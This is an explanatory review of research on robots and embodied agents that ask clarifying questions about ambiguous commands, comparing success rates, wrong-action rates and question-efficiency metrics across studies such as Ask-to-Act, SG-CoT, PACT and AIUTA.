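# Do Robots That Ask Before Acting Do Better? Measured Effects of Clarifying Questions on Success and Wrong Actions

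## What is compared, and how it is scored

People often leave out details when they tell a robot what to do. If someone says "Bring the cup" in a room with five cups, the robot has to guess which one they mean or ask. Asking takes up the person's time, but the robot may bring the wrong cup if it guesses. To compare the two approaches, roboticists give the same commands to an agent that asks and an agent that acts on its best guess.

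*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) traces how this research developed. Early systems asked for more information when several regions of a camera image matched a phrase. Later systems worked in clutter, where one object can block another, and chose questions whose answers would split the remaining candidates. Researchers then studied when a robot should ask at all, and by then large language models were planning the robots' actions.

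### One command, five cups

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the cup example to introduce Ask-to-Act, a task in simulated homes. The user wants one particular green cup but says only "the cup". While searching, the robot finds two red cups, a white one and two green ones. If it asks whether the user wants a green cup and the user says yes, two candidates remain. If those two are in different places, the robot can identify the right one by asking about its location.

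The robot here is an *embodied agent*, meaning a physical robot or a simulated body in a virtual building that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. An *ambiguous command* fits two or more actions in the scene, only some of which the user wants. In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turn part of this definition into a rule that a program can check. Under their rule, a command is ambiguous if more than one object in the scene has all the attributes it mentions.

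That rule doesn't account for what the user would accept. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks for a soda and would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. Both drinks match the request, but the robot doesn't need to ask which one to bring.

Test sets also differ in which commands they count as ambiguous. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) separates a command that matches two bottles from a command to pick up a red mug that is not there and a command to open a window that is already open. A robot should not simply act in any of these cases, but only the first requires it to choose between objects. Rana and colleagues count a missing object as ambiguity, so a third of their ambiguous trials contain no matching target. Liu and Yang instead distinguish commands that are unclear from precise commands given when the robot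 has a poor view. If a label faces away from the camera, for example, the robot can move the camera and read it, but it cannot find out by looking which medicine a person wants if the person has not said.

A *clarifying question* is one the robot asks the user about what a command means before committing to the action in doubt. The *answerer* is whoever replies: a person, a language model playing the user, or a program that knows the right target. An *oracle* is an answerer with access to the true target, so its replies are always correct. Ramrakhya and colleagues use a language model that reads the simulator's hidden state and replies yes or no. In *ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user gives a detailed first reply and becomes less likely to help with each further question, as a tired person might.

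The *direct-acting agent* is the comparison agent, which cannot or does not ask questions and acts on its best guess. The *ambiguity share* is the fraction of test commands that are ambiguous.

### The comparison agents

The measured benefit of asking is the asking agent's success rate minus another agent's, so it depends on which agent the experimenters choose for comparison.

One possible baseline is an agent trained to do the task without asking questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues removed the question action from their asking agent's design and trained the resulting agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It succeeded in 33.7% of episodes in unfamiliar scenes, against 89.8% for the asking agent. Because each agent was trained for its own conditions, this baseline fairly represents a robot designed without dialogue in mind. But the comparison doesn't separate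 the benefit of getting answers from the effect of training, because the asking agent earned a reward for every useful question. The team also trained an agent that could ask questions but earned rewards only for steps such as picking up the right cup. It succeeded in 34.9% of episodes and asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary. In this experiment, being able to ask added about one percentage point, and the rest of the gain came with training that rewarded good questions.

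Removing a trained agent's ability to ask takes less work, because it needs no second round of training. Zhou and colleagues tested an agent that searches simulated rooms for one object among two to five candidates. Its success rate fell from 61.5% to 10.5% without the Ask action. A robot that picked a candidate at random and always reached it would succeed about 32% of the time if the four set sizes were equally common, and 20% of the time if every set had five. Because the agent did worse than chance without the Ask action, part of the 51-point drop probably reflects damage to the agent rather than the loss of answers. Zhou and colleagues say that they removed the Ask action, but not whether they then retrained the agent. If they did not, the drop is easy to explain, because an agent that has learned to ask first and then follow the answer has not practised searching without one.

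Silencing does less harm when the rule for asking is outside the model. In Ren and colleagues' system, a language model scores a list of possible next actions, and a separate statistical procedure, conformal prediction, then determines whether more than one option remains open. Their "No Help" agent always executes the highest-scoring option. Because the model was not trained to depend on answers, this agent loses only the answers.

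*MIGU* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a mobile robot that interprets instructions together with pointing gestures. The robot planned correctly in 83.3% of trials with clarification off and 91.7% with it on. These percentages, and those for the two weaker variants in the same test, are all consistent with a set of 24 trials. If there were 24, the robot planned correctly in two more trials with clarification on.

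The silenced agent has one advantage as a baseline over an agent that was never trained to ask. Training may improve how well a model interprets images as well as how well it asks questions, and comparing the trained model with its silenced version keeps the first effect out of the result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) uses this control for a model that answers questions about images. Its developers trained the model to ask, then told it to answer directly and measured the difference.

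Picking at random among the candidate objects shows how often an agent can succeed by chance. Ramrakhya and colleagues had a program choose one of the matching objects at random and a perfect planner deliver it. This agent succeeded in 37.3% of episodes in unfamiliar scenes and 23.7% on a harder set of unfamiliar tasks, slightly more often than the agent trained without questions (33.7% and 22.4%). The trained agent had evidently learned nothing that helped it guess. But the perfect planner raises the random agent's score because it never drops an object or gets lost. A closer comparison would pick at random and then use the asking agent's body and navigation.

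Experimenters can also give an agent the full description at the start ("bring the green cup from the kitchen counter"). If this agent is otherwise identical to the asking agent, the gap between their results shows how much is lost through bad questions, misread answers and failures to ask. The agents are seldom identical. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave the resolved instruction to comparison robots that run on different control models, and acknowledges that this gave them an information advantage. The results therefore reflect differences in motor skill as well as information. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one navigation system on both full descriptions and commands that name only a category, but took them from two benchmarks with different time limits, so the gap in success rates may also reflect differences between the benchmarks. A full description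 also helps the agent while it is still searching, before it has seen enough to ask a useful question.

The last common comparison is with an agent that always asks. It isolates the value of deciding when to ask, provided that the questions and the use of the answers stay the same. They did not stay the same in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Their rule-based agent always asks one question at the start and then goes to the most likely place. It succeeded in 18.9% of episodes, compared with 21.3% for an agent that used the same untrained language model but chose when to ask. The trained agent succeeded in 61.5%, so most of its lead over the rule-based agent must come from something other than timing. An older navigation experiment, *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), has a cleaner design. It compares a learned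 rule for requesting help with agents that never ask, that use up their allowance of requests at the beginning, or that spread the same allowance over random moments. Each agent also kept one rule through training and testing, which avoids the problem of the silenced agent.

Every agent in a comparison should face the same scenes. Liu and Yang reset the same objects, camera position and instruction for each of four methods on a real robot arm. But in two of their scenarios, the user's reply determines which medicine counts as correct, and the direct-acting robot never receives a reply. They recorded its choice as "unsupported". A fairer test would fix the target in advance and hide it from every agent.

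### Four ways an episode can end

An episode, one attempt at one command, can end in four ways:

- **Right action.** The robot does what the user wanted.
- **Wrong action.** It carries out something the user did not want, such as delivering a red cup instead of the green one.
- **Failed execution.** It settles on the right cup but drops it or cannot reach it.
- **Stopped without acting.** It refuses, runs out of time, or is still asking when the episode ends.

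If a robot brings the wrong cup and swaps it after a complaint, this counts as a wrong action, because the mistake has already happened. Scoring only the final state of the room would count it as a success.

The *success rate* is the share of episodes with a right action, so the other three outcomes count equally as failures. The *wrong-action rate* counts only the second outcome. The *unsafe-action rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot takes an action the test defines as hazardous. Ren and colleagues give the example of a command to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls is metal.

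Suppose two robots each receive the same 100 commands, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Outcome | Direct-acting robot | Asking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 66 | 64 |
| Wrong action | 28 | 5 |
| Failed execution | 4 | 9 |
| Stopped without acting | 2 | 22 |

The direct-acting robot has a slightly higher success rate, 66% to 64%, but it delivers the wrong thing 28 times, compared with 5 for the asking robot. Of its 94 completed deliveries, 66 (70%) are right, compared with 64 of 69 (93%) for the asking robot. Which robot is better depends on how much harm a wrong delivery does. If each right delivery earns one point and each wrong one loses *w* points, the totals are 66 − 28*w* and 64 − 5*w*, which are equal when *w* is 2/23, or about 0.09. The asking robot therefore scores higher if a wrong delivery does more than a tenth as much harm as a right one does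 good. A metal bowl in a microwave clearly does that much harm, but a wrong cup may not.

Few experiments report all four outcomes, but several report enough to separate some of them. Ren and colleagues report plan success and task success separately. In a food-sorting test, their asking robot had the right plan in 76% of trials and finished the job in 74%, so execution accounts for only a small part of the failures. The 24% of trials without the right plan may combine two different outcomes. If the robot's shortlist contains several options and the right one is missing, the human halts the robot. If the shortlist contains a single wrong option, the robot carries it out. The success rate does not distinguish between these outcomes, although the difference would matter a good deal to a user.

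Lin and colleagues score the dialogue separately from the physical task, and their robot can signal a refusal, for instance when the object is absent. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without questions, shows how much separate scoring can matter. It required agents in simulated houses to end each episode with a correct report on the state of the task. Two models reached the desired state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When success also required a correct report, their rates were 37.1% and 17.4%.

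Correct actions also need checking, because some are lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes a review of 23 successes by one model. In 20 of them, the model selected the correct item while the request could still be read in at least two ways. Robots can also succeed by guessing. With five cups and no clues about which one is meant, a robot that never asks will be right one time in five, and the success rate counts that guess as a full success.

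### Counting the questions

The *help rate* is the share of episodes, or of decisions, at which the robot asks. The figure can vary greatly with the unit. In the food-sorting test of Ren and colleagues, where each trial had three items to sort, the same robot asked at 58% of its steps and in 92% of its trials. The two figures describe much the same behaviour, because a robot that asks independently with probability 0.58 at each of three steps has a 1 − 0.42³, or 93%, chance of asking at least once. A help rate per step in one experiment therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a help rate per trial in another.

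The help rate also doesn't measure whether the questions were necessary. If two robots get the same ten commands, five of them ambiguous, and one asks only about the ambiguous five while the other asks only about the clear five, both have a help rate of 50%. The second robot's questions are *unneeded questions*, because the command and the scene already determined what to do. *CLEAT* (2026), a study of text-based agents, reports the same problem in real data. Methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is necessary.

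It is therefore better to count the two errors separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does so for software agents that can change a user's files or records. In 192 of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks (38.8%), the agent changed something before asking. On clear tasks, agents made the opposite error, stopping with a question and leaving the work undone, in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that always asks avoids the first error, which leads to wrong actions, but makes the second, which wastes the user's time.

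The number of questions is a poor measure of effort if some answers are longer than others, so Kwon and colleagues also measure the length of the replies. On one part of their benchmark, an older method asked 1.2 questions per episode and drew 109.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reply from the simulated user. Their own method asked 2.2 yes-or-no questions and drew 4.2 tokens. The question averages cover only episodes in which the robot asked something, so a robot that asks two questions in each of five episodes and none in the other 95 has an average of 2.0, although it asks 0.1 questions per command.

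Ramrakhya and colleagues relate the number of questions to the number that the command requires. Let *K* be the smallest number of questions that would resolve the ambiguity. Then:

Question ratio = (relevant questions + irrelevant questions) / *K*

A ratio of 1 means the robot asked exactly as many questions as it needed to, though not necessarily the right ones. The paper counts lower ratios as better, so a robot that never asks gets the best possible ratio, zero. For a clear command, *K* is zero and the ratio is undefined, so it cannot measure unneeded questions about clear commands.

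Their second measure, the Ambiguity-Resolution Efficiency Score, combines questions and success. For a single episode:

Efficiency score = *S* / (1 + |relevant questions − *K*| + irrelevant questions)

*S* is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it does not. The absolute value penalizes a missing question as much as an extra one. The table shows both measures for a command that requires two questions.

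| What the robot does (*K* = 2) | Question ratio | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 2 relevant questions, brings the right cup | 1 | 1 |
| Asks 3 relevant questions, brings the right cup | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Asks 2 relevant and 2 irrelevant questions, brings the right cup | 2 | 1/3 |
| Asks nothing, guesses right | 0 | 1/3 |
| Asks 2 relevant questions, brings the wrong cup | 1 | 0 |
| Asks 2 relevant questions, then stops | 1 | 0 |

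A robot that succeeds by a lucky guess scores the same as a careful one that succeeds but asks two unnecessary questions. With *K* = 1, the lucky guess scores 1/2. A wrong delivery scores no lower than a safe stop.

The efficiency score, averaged over many episodes, can also hide large differences in success. Ramrakhya and colleagues gave a language model a complete written description of the scene and tested it with and without worked examples in its instructions. The examples raised its success rate from 56.1% to 96.2%, but its efficiency score fell from 50.5 to 49.7. Choosing by efficiency score would therefore favor the version without examples, which fails in almost half of all episodes. Zhou and colleagues instead assign each question a penalty, add it to the penalties for the robot's other actions, and reduce the success rate when the average total for a successful episode exceeds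 a set limit.

One efficiency score in the Ask-to-Act results seems inconsistent with the tasks, which Ramrakhya and colleagues describe as needing one to four rounds of dialogue. The agent trained without questions had a success rate of 33.7% and an efficiency score of 25.7. If every command had required at least one question, a success without asking could have earned no more than 1/2, and the score could not have exceeded 16.9. By the formula, more than half of that agent's successes must have come on commands that required no question. Either some commands were clear, or the published averages follow a slightly different rule.

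### Scoring the decision to ask

Rana and colleagues score the decision to ask with *ambiguity detection accuracy*:

Detection accuracy = (ambiguous trials in which the robot asks + clear trials in which it carries out the correct actions) / all trials

Ambiguous and clear trials are scored differently. In an ambiguous trial, the robot earns the point by asking any question, even a useless one. In a clear trial, it has to complete the right actions, so a planning mistake counts as a detection failure.

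The score depends heavily on how many of the trials are ambiguous. Rana and colleagues ran 400 trials and count 300 as ambiguous and 100 as clear. A robot that did nothing but ask questions would score 75% (300/400). Their system scored 80% with the stronger of two language models, and the best earlier method scored 76%. If only 40 of the 400 trials had been ambiguous, the robot that only asks would have scored 10%.

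*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* reports precision and recall, which are harder to score well on with a blanket policy. Precision is the share of the robot's questions that concern ambiguous commands, and recall is the share of ambiguous commands it asks about. The robot that always asks has perfect recall in both versions of the test, but its precision is 75% in the first and 10% in the second.

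A robot that detects an ambiguity may still fail to resolve it. When Rana and colleagues duplicated the target object, their system asked in 77% of trials and completed the task in 51%. The robot had to label the type of ambiguity as well as ask, and a wrong label ended the trial. When the command was vague ("place something over the green bowl"), the system asked in 99% of trials and completed the task in 98%. A system can detect vague wording from the text alone, but it has to examine the scene to notice a duplicate object. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of agents that answer questions about their surroundings, found that models rely more on cues in the text than on what they see. A high detection score on a test full of vague wording may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a robot will handle a scene with several similar objects.

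## Fetching household objects in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can give the same command in the same room to an agent that asks questions and one that doesn't, and hide the target from both. The most direct comparison of this kind is Ask-to-Act, the source of the cup example. Ramrakhya and colleagues ran it in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of home interiors, with 63 furnished scenes for training and 20 others for testing.

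### How Ask-to-Act works

The robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot that sees through a camera. At each step it either asks a question or picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the coffee table". The simulator carries out the skills, so the robot does not control its own joints, and the success rate mostly reflects whether it found and chose the right object.

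The robot can ask only about an object's appearance ("Is it the red cup?"), location ("Is it on the kitchen counter?") or size ("Is it the large cup?"). The language model generates the simulated user's yes-or-no answers before training starts, which is practical only because the questions are so restricted. The simulated user therefore never misunderstands a question or adds a detail that would identify the object immediately.

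The robot is tested on "unseen scenes," which have new layouts but the same kinds of ambiguity as in training, and on "unseen tasks," which also require more questions. In training, for instance, the robot had to tell apart two objects of different colors, while in the unseen tasks it has to tell apart three or four.

The robot's controller is a vision-and-language model with half a billion parameters, which is small. Reinforcement learning trained it over 50 million steps, with this reward at each step:

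Reward = 10 × (task completed) + 2.5 × (subgoal reached) + (1/*K*) × (useful question) − 0.05 × (question over budget) − 0.01

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. *K* is again the smallest number of questions that resolves the ambiguity, so useful questions earn one point in total, no matter how many the command requires. The default budget is also *K*. A language model lists the subgoals for each task and the sequences of questions that would identify the target. If four cups are on one table, asking "Is it on the table?" earns nothing, because the answer rules out none of them.

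These coefficients penalize questions very lightly. A question over budget loses the robot 0.06 points, including the penalty for the step, while completing the task earns 10. Counting only those two terms, an extra question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, which is consistent with such a small penalty.

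### With and without questions

The table shows six agents from the experiment. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by *K*.

| Agent | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks | Question ratio (scenes / tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, can ask | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Trained without the question action | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 / 0 |
| Random pick with a perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |
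| Rewarded for subgoals only, can ask | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Rewarded for completion only, can ask | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Trained to imitate example episodes, can ask | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |

The agent that asked questions beat the agent trained without them by 56.1 points in unseen scenes and 42.8 points on unseen tasks. Asking removed about 85% of failures in unseen scenes and about 55% on unseen tasks.

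A random pick among *n* objects is right with probability 1/*n*, so the random picker's success rate of 37.3% corresponds to between two and three matching objects per scene, and its 23.7% to about four. The silent agent achieved 90% of the random picker's success rate in one test and 95% in the other. A robot would get the same results if it chose at random and then failed one delivery in ten or twenty because of poor searching or navigation. The silent agent's low score is therefore due more to not knowing which object was wanted than to a lack of skill.

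If the asking agent lost a similar share of deliveries to poor execution, its 89.8% success rate in unseen scenes would mean it chose the right object almost every time. By the same reasoning, it chose the wrong object or never chose one in roughly three in ten episodes on unseen tasks. Both estimates are inferences, since Ramrakhya and colleagues do not count wrong deliveries, but they do show that success fell as commands required more questions.

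The silent agent's efficiency score of 25.7 in unseen scenes is still puzzling, because it could not exceed 16.9 if every command required a question. Its score on unseen tasks, 9.2, is within the corresponding limit of 11.2. Some commands in the unseen scenes may have been clear, but they would have to make up at least 17.7% of the episodes to produce a score of 25.7. A random pick always succeeds when there is only one candidate, so the random picker's 37.3% success rate would then imply a rate of just 24% on the remaining commands. Those commands would be as hard to guess as the unseen tasks, which the team designed to be harder. An error in the score, or an unstated rule for computing it, seems more likely. The success rates don't depend on the score, and if some commands were clear, the benefit of asking on the ambiguous ones was more than 56 points.

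### Why being able to ask was not enough

The agent rewarded only for subgoals could ask the same questions and get the same correct answers, yet in unseen scenes it did no better than guessing. On unseen tasks it scored 16.5%, lower than the 22.4% scored by the agent that could not ask questions.

The likely reason is the delay between a question and its reward. Under the subgoal reward, the robot gets nothing for a good question until it reaches or picks up the right cup, perhaps many steps later. To learn from that reward, it must first happen to find the cups, ask a question that distinguishes them, and act on the answer. Under the full reward, the robot gets a reward as soon as it asks a useful question. When rewarded only for completing the task, the robot never completed it and stopped asking questions.

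Imitation worked better, but not nearly as well as training with the full reward. The team generated about 40,000 successful example episodes and trained the same model to copy them. On unseen tasks, this agent asked fewer questions than the commands required, which Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest is one reason it succeeded less often.

In a small experiment, *OntoPlan* (2026) tested its planner on ten ambiguous household instructions, once with a person answering its questions and once with a fixed automatic reply. The reply decided the outcome for at least two of the instructions. When told to put the coffee cups back where they originally were, the planner asked where that was. It reached the goal when the person named the kitchen and failed with the automatic reply. For another instruction, it asked which object had broken during cooking the day before, and it succeeded only when the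 person answered that it was the oven.

### Knowing what is in the room

To ask a good question, the robot must also know which objects the user might mean. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, giving it worked examples but no further training. With a complete written list of the objects and their locations, it succeeded in 96.2% of episodes in unseen scenes and 94.7% on unseen tasks. When it had to find the objects by moving around, its success fell to 61.8% and 49.2%, even though it could still ask questions and the answers were just as reliable. A robot that has found only two of five cups can ask a sensible question about those two and still miss the one the user wants.

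When given camera images instead of text, GPT-4o succeeded in 25.2% and 19.8% of episodes, less often than the random picker with its perfect planner. The small trained model also worked from images, which makes its 89.8% more impressive. It beat the best agent with a partial view by 28.0 points in unseen scenes and 16.0 points on unseen tasks. The paper's abstract gives margins of 40.3 and 19.1 points, which do not match the paper's results.

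Among agents that work from images, newer models do somewhat better. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 65 deliberately ambiguous fetching tasks in simulated homes. A language model played the user and named the target only after the robot reported seeing it. GPT-4o succeeded in 40.0% of these tasks, GPT-5 in 52.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 53.8%.

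The team also trained a model with eight billion parameters. It succeeded in 36.9% of the ambiguous tasks after one round of imitation, and in 56.9% after reinforcement learning that also rewarded valid questions. Better questions don't account for all of the 20-point gain, because the same training raised success by 3.5 to 12.5 points on three other groups of tasks, whose instructions described in detail what the robot should do. With a second round of imitation and no reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in 50.8% of the ambiguous tasks. Mi and colleagues did not test the agent with questions switched off, so their results don't show how much it gained from the answers.

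The failure analysis shows a limit to how much answers can help. In 94.3% of 4,431 failed training runs, the robot completed the pick-and-place sequence with the wrong object. In one test episode, the instruction described a white alarm clock in detail, but the robot took the blue one beside it. A user's answer of "the white one" will not help a robot that cannot match those words to the right part of the image.

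The simulated user was a reasonable substitute for a person. On 50 of the tasks, the agent succeeded 27 times when a human answered its questions and 29 times when the language model did, although the human's replies averaged 4.3 words and the model's 30.2. The few extra failures with the human came mainly when a short reply did not distinguish the target from similar objects.

### Larger question budgets

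Users differ in how many questions they are willing to answer to avoid getting the wrong cup. To test the effect of allowing more questions, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate agents with budgets of *K*, *K* + 1, *K* + 2 and *K* + 4 questions. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions relative to the minimum. They also did better on unseen tasks. The team published these results as curves, without the exact numbers.

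The robot could exceed its budget of *K* questions, losing 0.05 points for each extra one, and the default agent routinely did. The experiment therefore compares slightly different penalties for extra questions, and does not show how a robot would perform if the user stopped answering after *K* questions.

In another of their plots, the asking agent's success rate falls as the number of questions per episode increases to about ten, then rises again with more questions. Harder commands require more questions and also fail more often, so the fall doesn't mean that the first ten questions did harm. The budget experiment avoids this problem because every agent faces the same mix of commands.

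### Blocks and bowls on a table

SG-CoT, a system by Rana and colleagues, works on a simpler task. A simulated arm moves blocks and bowls around a table, and all the objects are in view from the start. The system first converts the camera image into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model then looks up parts of the graph, one step at a time, until it can act or ask a clarifying question.

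Suppose the command is to move "the block inside the red bowl". The model looks up red bowls and finds two. It then looks up what is inside them and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, so it asks which block the user meant. The model's success rate was 78% with successive lookups like these, 53% with a single lookup, and 39% when it received the whole graph at once without lookups.

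A wrong label for the type of ambiguity ends the trial. After a correct label, the answerer gives the robot the missing target, even if the question is clumsy.

Rana and colleagues compared SG-CoT with three earlier methods. CLARA estimates how uncertain the language model is, Inner Monologue feeds the results of each action back to the model, and ProgPrompt writes the plan as a program. All three could ask questions in this test. The table gives success rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger of the two language models.

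| Method | Duplicate target | Missing target | Vague wording | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-CoT | 51% | 86% | 98% | 78% |
| Inner Monologue | 62% | 48% | 93% | 68% |
| CLARA | 47% | 33% | 60% | 49% |
| ProgPrompt | 24% | 31% | 77% | 45% |

SG-CoT beat the next best method by 10 points overall, and by 11 with the weaker language model, although the abstract gives a minimum improvement of only 4%. Most of the lead came from commands whose target was missing. When the target had duplicates, the case closest to the five cups, Inner Monologue succeeded more often, even though SG-CoT asked more often. Because of the extra lookups, SG-CoT's language model also takes in about 17 times as much text per episode as Inner Monologue's, by the paper's token counts.

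Every agent in the comparison asked questions, so these results show the value of asking better rather than of asking at all. The clear commands are a rough substitute for the missing comparison with a silent agent. Rana and colleagues do not list them separately, but if all 400 trials count equally, the overall figure implies a success rate of about 77% on clear commands, almost the same as the average for ambiguous ones. That would mean the answers made up for nearly everything the commands left out. The same arithmetic implies a detection accuracy of only about 48% on clear commands, so the robot may also have asked many unneeded questions. These implied figures are shaky because, for ProgPrompt, they give a higher detection accuracy than success rate on clear commands, which is hard to reconcile with a measure that requires the robot to carry out the right actions.

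### Helping the same person for several days

In the experiments so far, the robot starts afresh with every command. A household robot could remember earlier answers and ask less as it gets to know its user. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Habitat 3.0 with five household scenes and ten simulated people, each with a lasting personality and daily routine.

In each of a day's 12 one-hour steps, the robot watches a simulated person begin an activity and has to work out, without a command, how to help with the rest. In the easier version, the activity consists of three pick-and-place tasks, and the robot gets a written description of the one it watched. In the harder version, the activity consists of five tasks of any kind, and the robot gets no description. The test runs over five days with one person, or over nine segments that rotate among three people.

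The robot can ask at two points in each step, about what the person is trying to do and about what help they need. A reply replaces the robot's guess with the truth, so the robot is always right about the person's intention when it asks about it. The more interesting result is how few questions a robot needs to do well.

The main comparison agent, No-Ask, infers the person's needs in the same way but always acts on its inference without asking. A separate component decides when to ask, as in the system of Ren and colleagues, so switching that component off should not affect the rest of the robot. He and colleagues compared No-Ask with eight ways of deciding when to ask, five based on prompts to a language model and three on training.

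Their main version learns from four rewards. If the robot does not ask, it receives 1 when it was right and −1 when it was wrong. If it asks, it receives 1 − *c* when the question was needed and −*c* when it was not, where *c* is the price of a question. Let *p* be the probability that the robot would be wrong without asking. Then:

Expected reward for asking = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *p* − *c*

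Expected reward for not asking = (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

Asking is better when *p*, the robot's chance of being wrong, is greater than (1 + *c*)/3. Even with no penalty for questions (*c* = 0), this robot should ask only if *p* exceeds one in three. It has a much stronger incentive not to ask than the Ask-to-Act robot, for which a tiny improvement in the odds justifies another question.

The versions that asked questions generally identified people's intentions and needs better than those that did not, and the advantage was clearer in the harder version of the task. He et al. report this in curves without a table of values, so the results support the direction of the effect but can't be compared precisely with the 56 points in Ask-to-Act.

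They also score each method by its *clarification utility*:

Clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

By this measure, a robot that never asks questions and has 60% accuracy scores 0.60. A robot that asks at every second step needs 90% accuracy to match it. One that asks at every step cannot score above 0.50, even if it is always right. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it suits tasks in which a wrong guess does little harm.

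A language model prompted with two worked examples asked most often and was accurate but inefficient. Another prompted version asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. The main version and one other trained version were highly accurate with fewer questions. Both tended to ask a lot early and less once they had some history with the person.

In both Ask-to-Act and PACT, robots did better when they could ask questions, at least when the answers were correct. Success rose with the question budget in Ask-to-Act, while the methods that asked most often in PACT were not the most efficient. These results are compatible because Ask-to-Act varied the budget for a single training method, whereas PACT compared methods that differ in how well they judge when a question is needed. A larger budget can help a robot that recognizes when it needs to ask, even though robots with poor judgment waste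 the extra questions.

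## Searching a building for one particular object

The tabletop robot of Rana and colleagues had every block in view when it decided whether to ask, but a robot searching a building has to decide with less information. If the command is "find the cabinet" and the robot comes across a cabinet in the hall, it doesn't know whether there are more in other rooms. It can stop there, ask about this cabinet or move on. The typical wrong action is to stop at an object of the right kind that isn't the one the user meant. But if the robot moves on, it may pass the right cabinet and run out of time before it comes back.

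Moving around is also harder than in Ask-to-Act, which provided ready-made navigation skills. In the tests below, the robot moves 25 centimetres at a time through a building it has never seen. Success rates are much lower as a result, and many failures are unrelated to the command.

### Asking at each candidate

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task that much of the later work uses. A simulated robot starts at a random point in a 3D scan of a real home and receives only a category, as in "Find the picture". It has 500 actions to find the right picture and stop beside it. The test set, CoIN-Bench, has 1,649 episodes, each with about five look-alikes.

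Their agent, AIUTA, uses an existing exploration program called VLFM, which steers toward the most promising edge of the explored area. When the robot detects an object of the right category, AIUTA goes through four steps:

1. **Describe.** A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes the object. A language model then asks it for missing details.
2. **Check.** The language model turns the description into questions such as "Is the couch made of leather?" The vision-language model answers yes, no or "I don't know", and AIUTA drops any detail it is unsure about.
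3. **Score.** The language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the description fits the known facts about the target.
4. **Decide.** At 7 or above, the robot stops. Below 5, it moves on without asking. In between, it asks the user a question, adds the reply to the known facts and scores the object again, for up to four rounds.

The check in step 2 uses the probabilities that the vision-language model assigns to its three possible answers:

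Uncertainty = −(sum of *p* log *p* over the three answers) / log 3

The uncertainty is 0 when the model is sure of one answer and 1 when all three answers are equally likely. AIUTA keeps details with an uncertainty of 0.75 or less. For example, it keeps a detail if the probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, which give an uncertainty of 0.58, but drops it if they are 60%, 20% and 20%, which give 0.86.

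The thresholds leave one case unclear. If nothing is known about the target, the language model is supposed to return a score of −1, and the published rule then has the robot move on. In the paper's example, however, the robot asks about the first picture it finds, so the program presumably treats this case differently.

A more serious weakness is that the score measures how well one object fits the known facts, and other objects may fit them equally well. Once the user says the cabinet is wooden, the first wooden cabinet can score high enough for the robot to stop. When Kwon and colleagues reran AIUTA, it often stopped at a look-alike within 100 steps. In many other episodes, it reached the 500-step limit without choosing an object.

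AIUTA succeeded in 7.4%, 14.4% and 6.7% of episodes on the three parts of CoIN-Bench, compared with 0.4%, 0% and 0% for VLFM alone. It asked between one and two questions on average in its successful episodes. Taioli and colleagues attribute VLFM's failure to the many look-alikes, but in their supplementary data it stopped at a look-alike in only 0.8% to 4.6% of episodes. In more than 95%, it didn't stop at any object of the right category. A robot that lacked only the user's answers would have stopped at some cabinet nearly every time, and at the right one about one time in six. AIUTA also rejects false detections in step 2, which could help even if nobody answered its questions. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the answers contributed.

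Taioli and colleagues also tested parts of AIUTA separately. With both the self-checking and the rule for moving on without a question, it succeeded in 14.5% of episodes and asked an average of 1.7 questions. Without the rule, it succeeded in 9.9% and asked 4.6, so the extra questions didn't help. The success rates in this test all fit a set of 152 episodes, in which case the difference would be only seven successes.

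As a check on the simulated user, the robot's questions were also answered by 20 volunteers in 40 episodes. The robot succeeded in 17 episodes (42.5%) with the volunteers and the same number with the simulated user. With so few episodes, a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected, but there is no sign that the simulated user made the task easier.

### Collecting candidates before asking

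ProCompNav, a system by Kwon and colleagues, has the robot find candidates to compare before deciding which object is the target. The robot explores until it has found five candidates or used 400 of its 500 steps. It views each candidate from several angles, and a model writes a description from those views.

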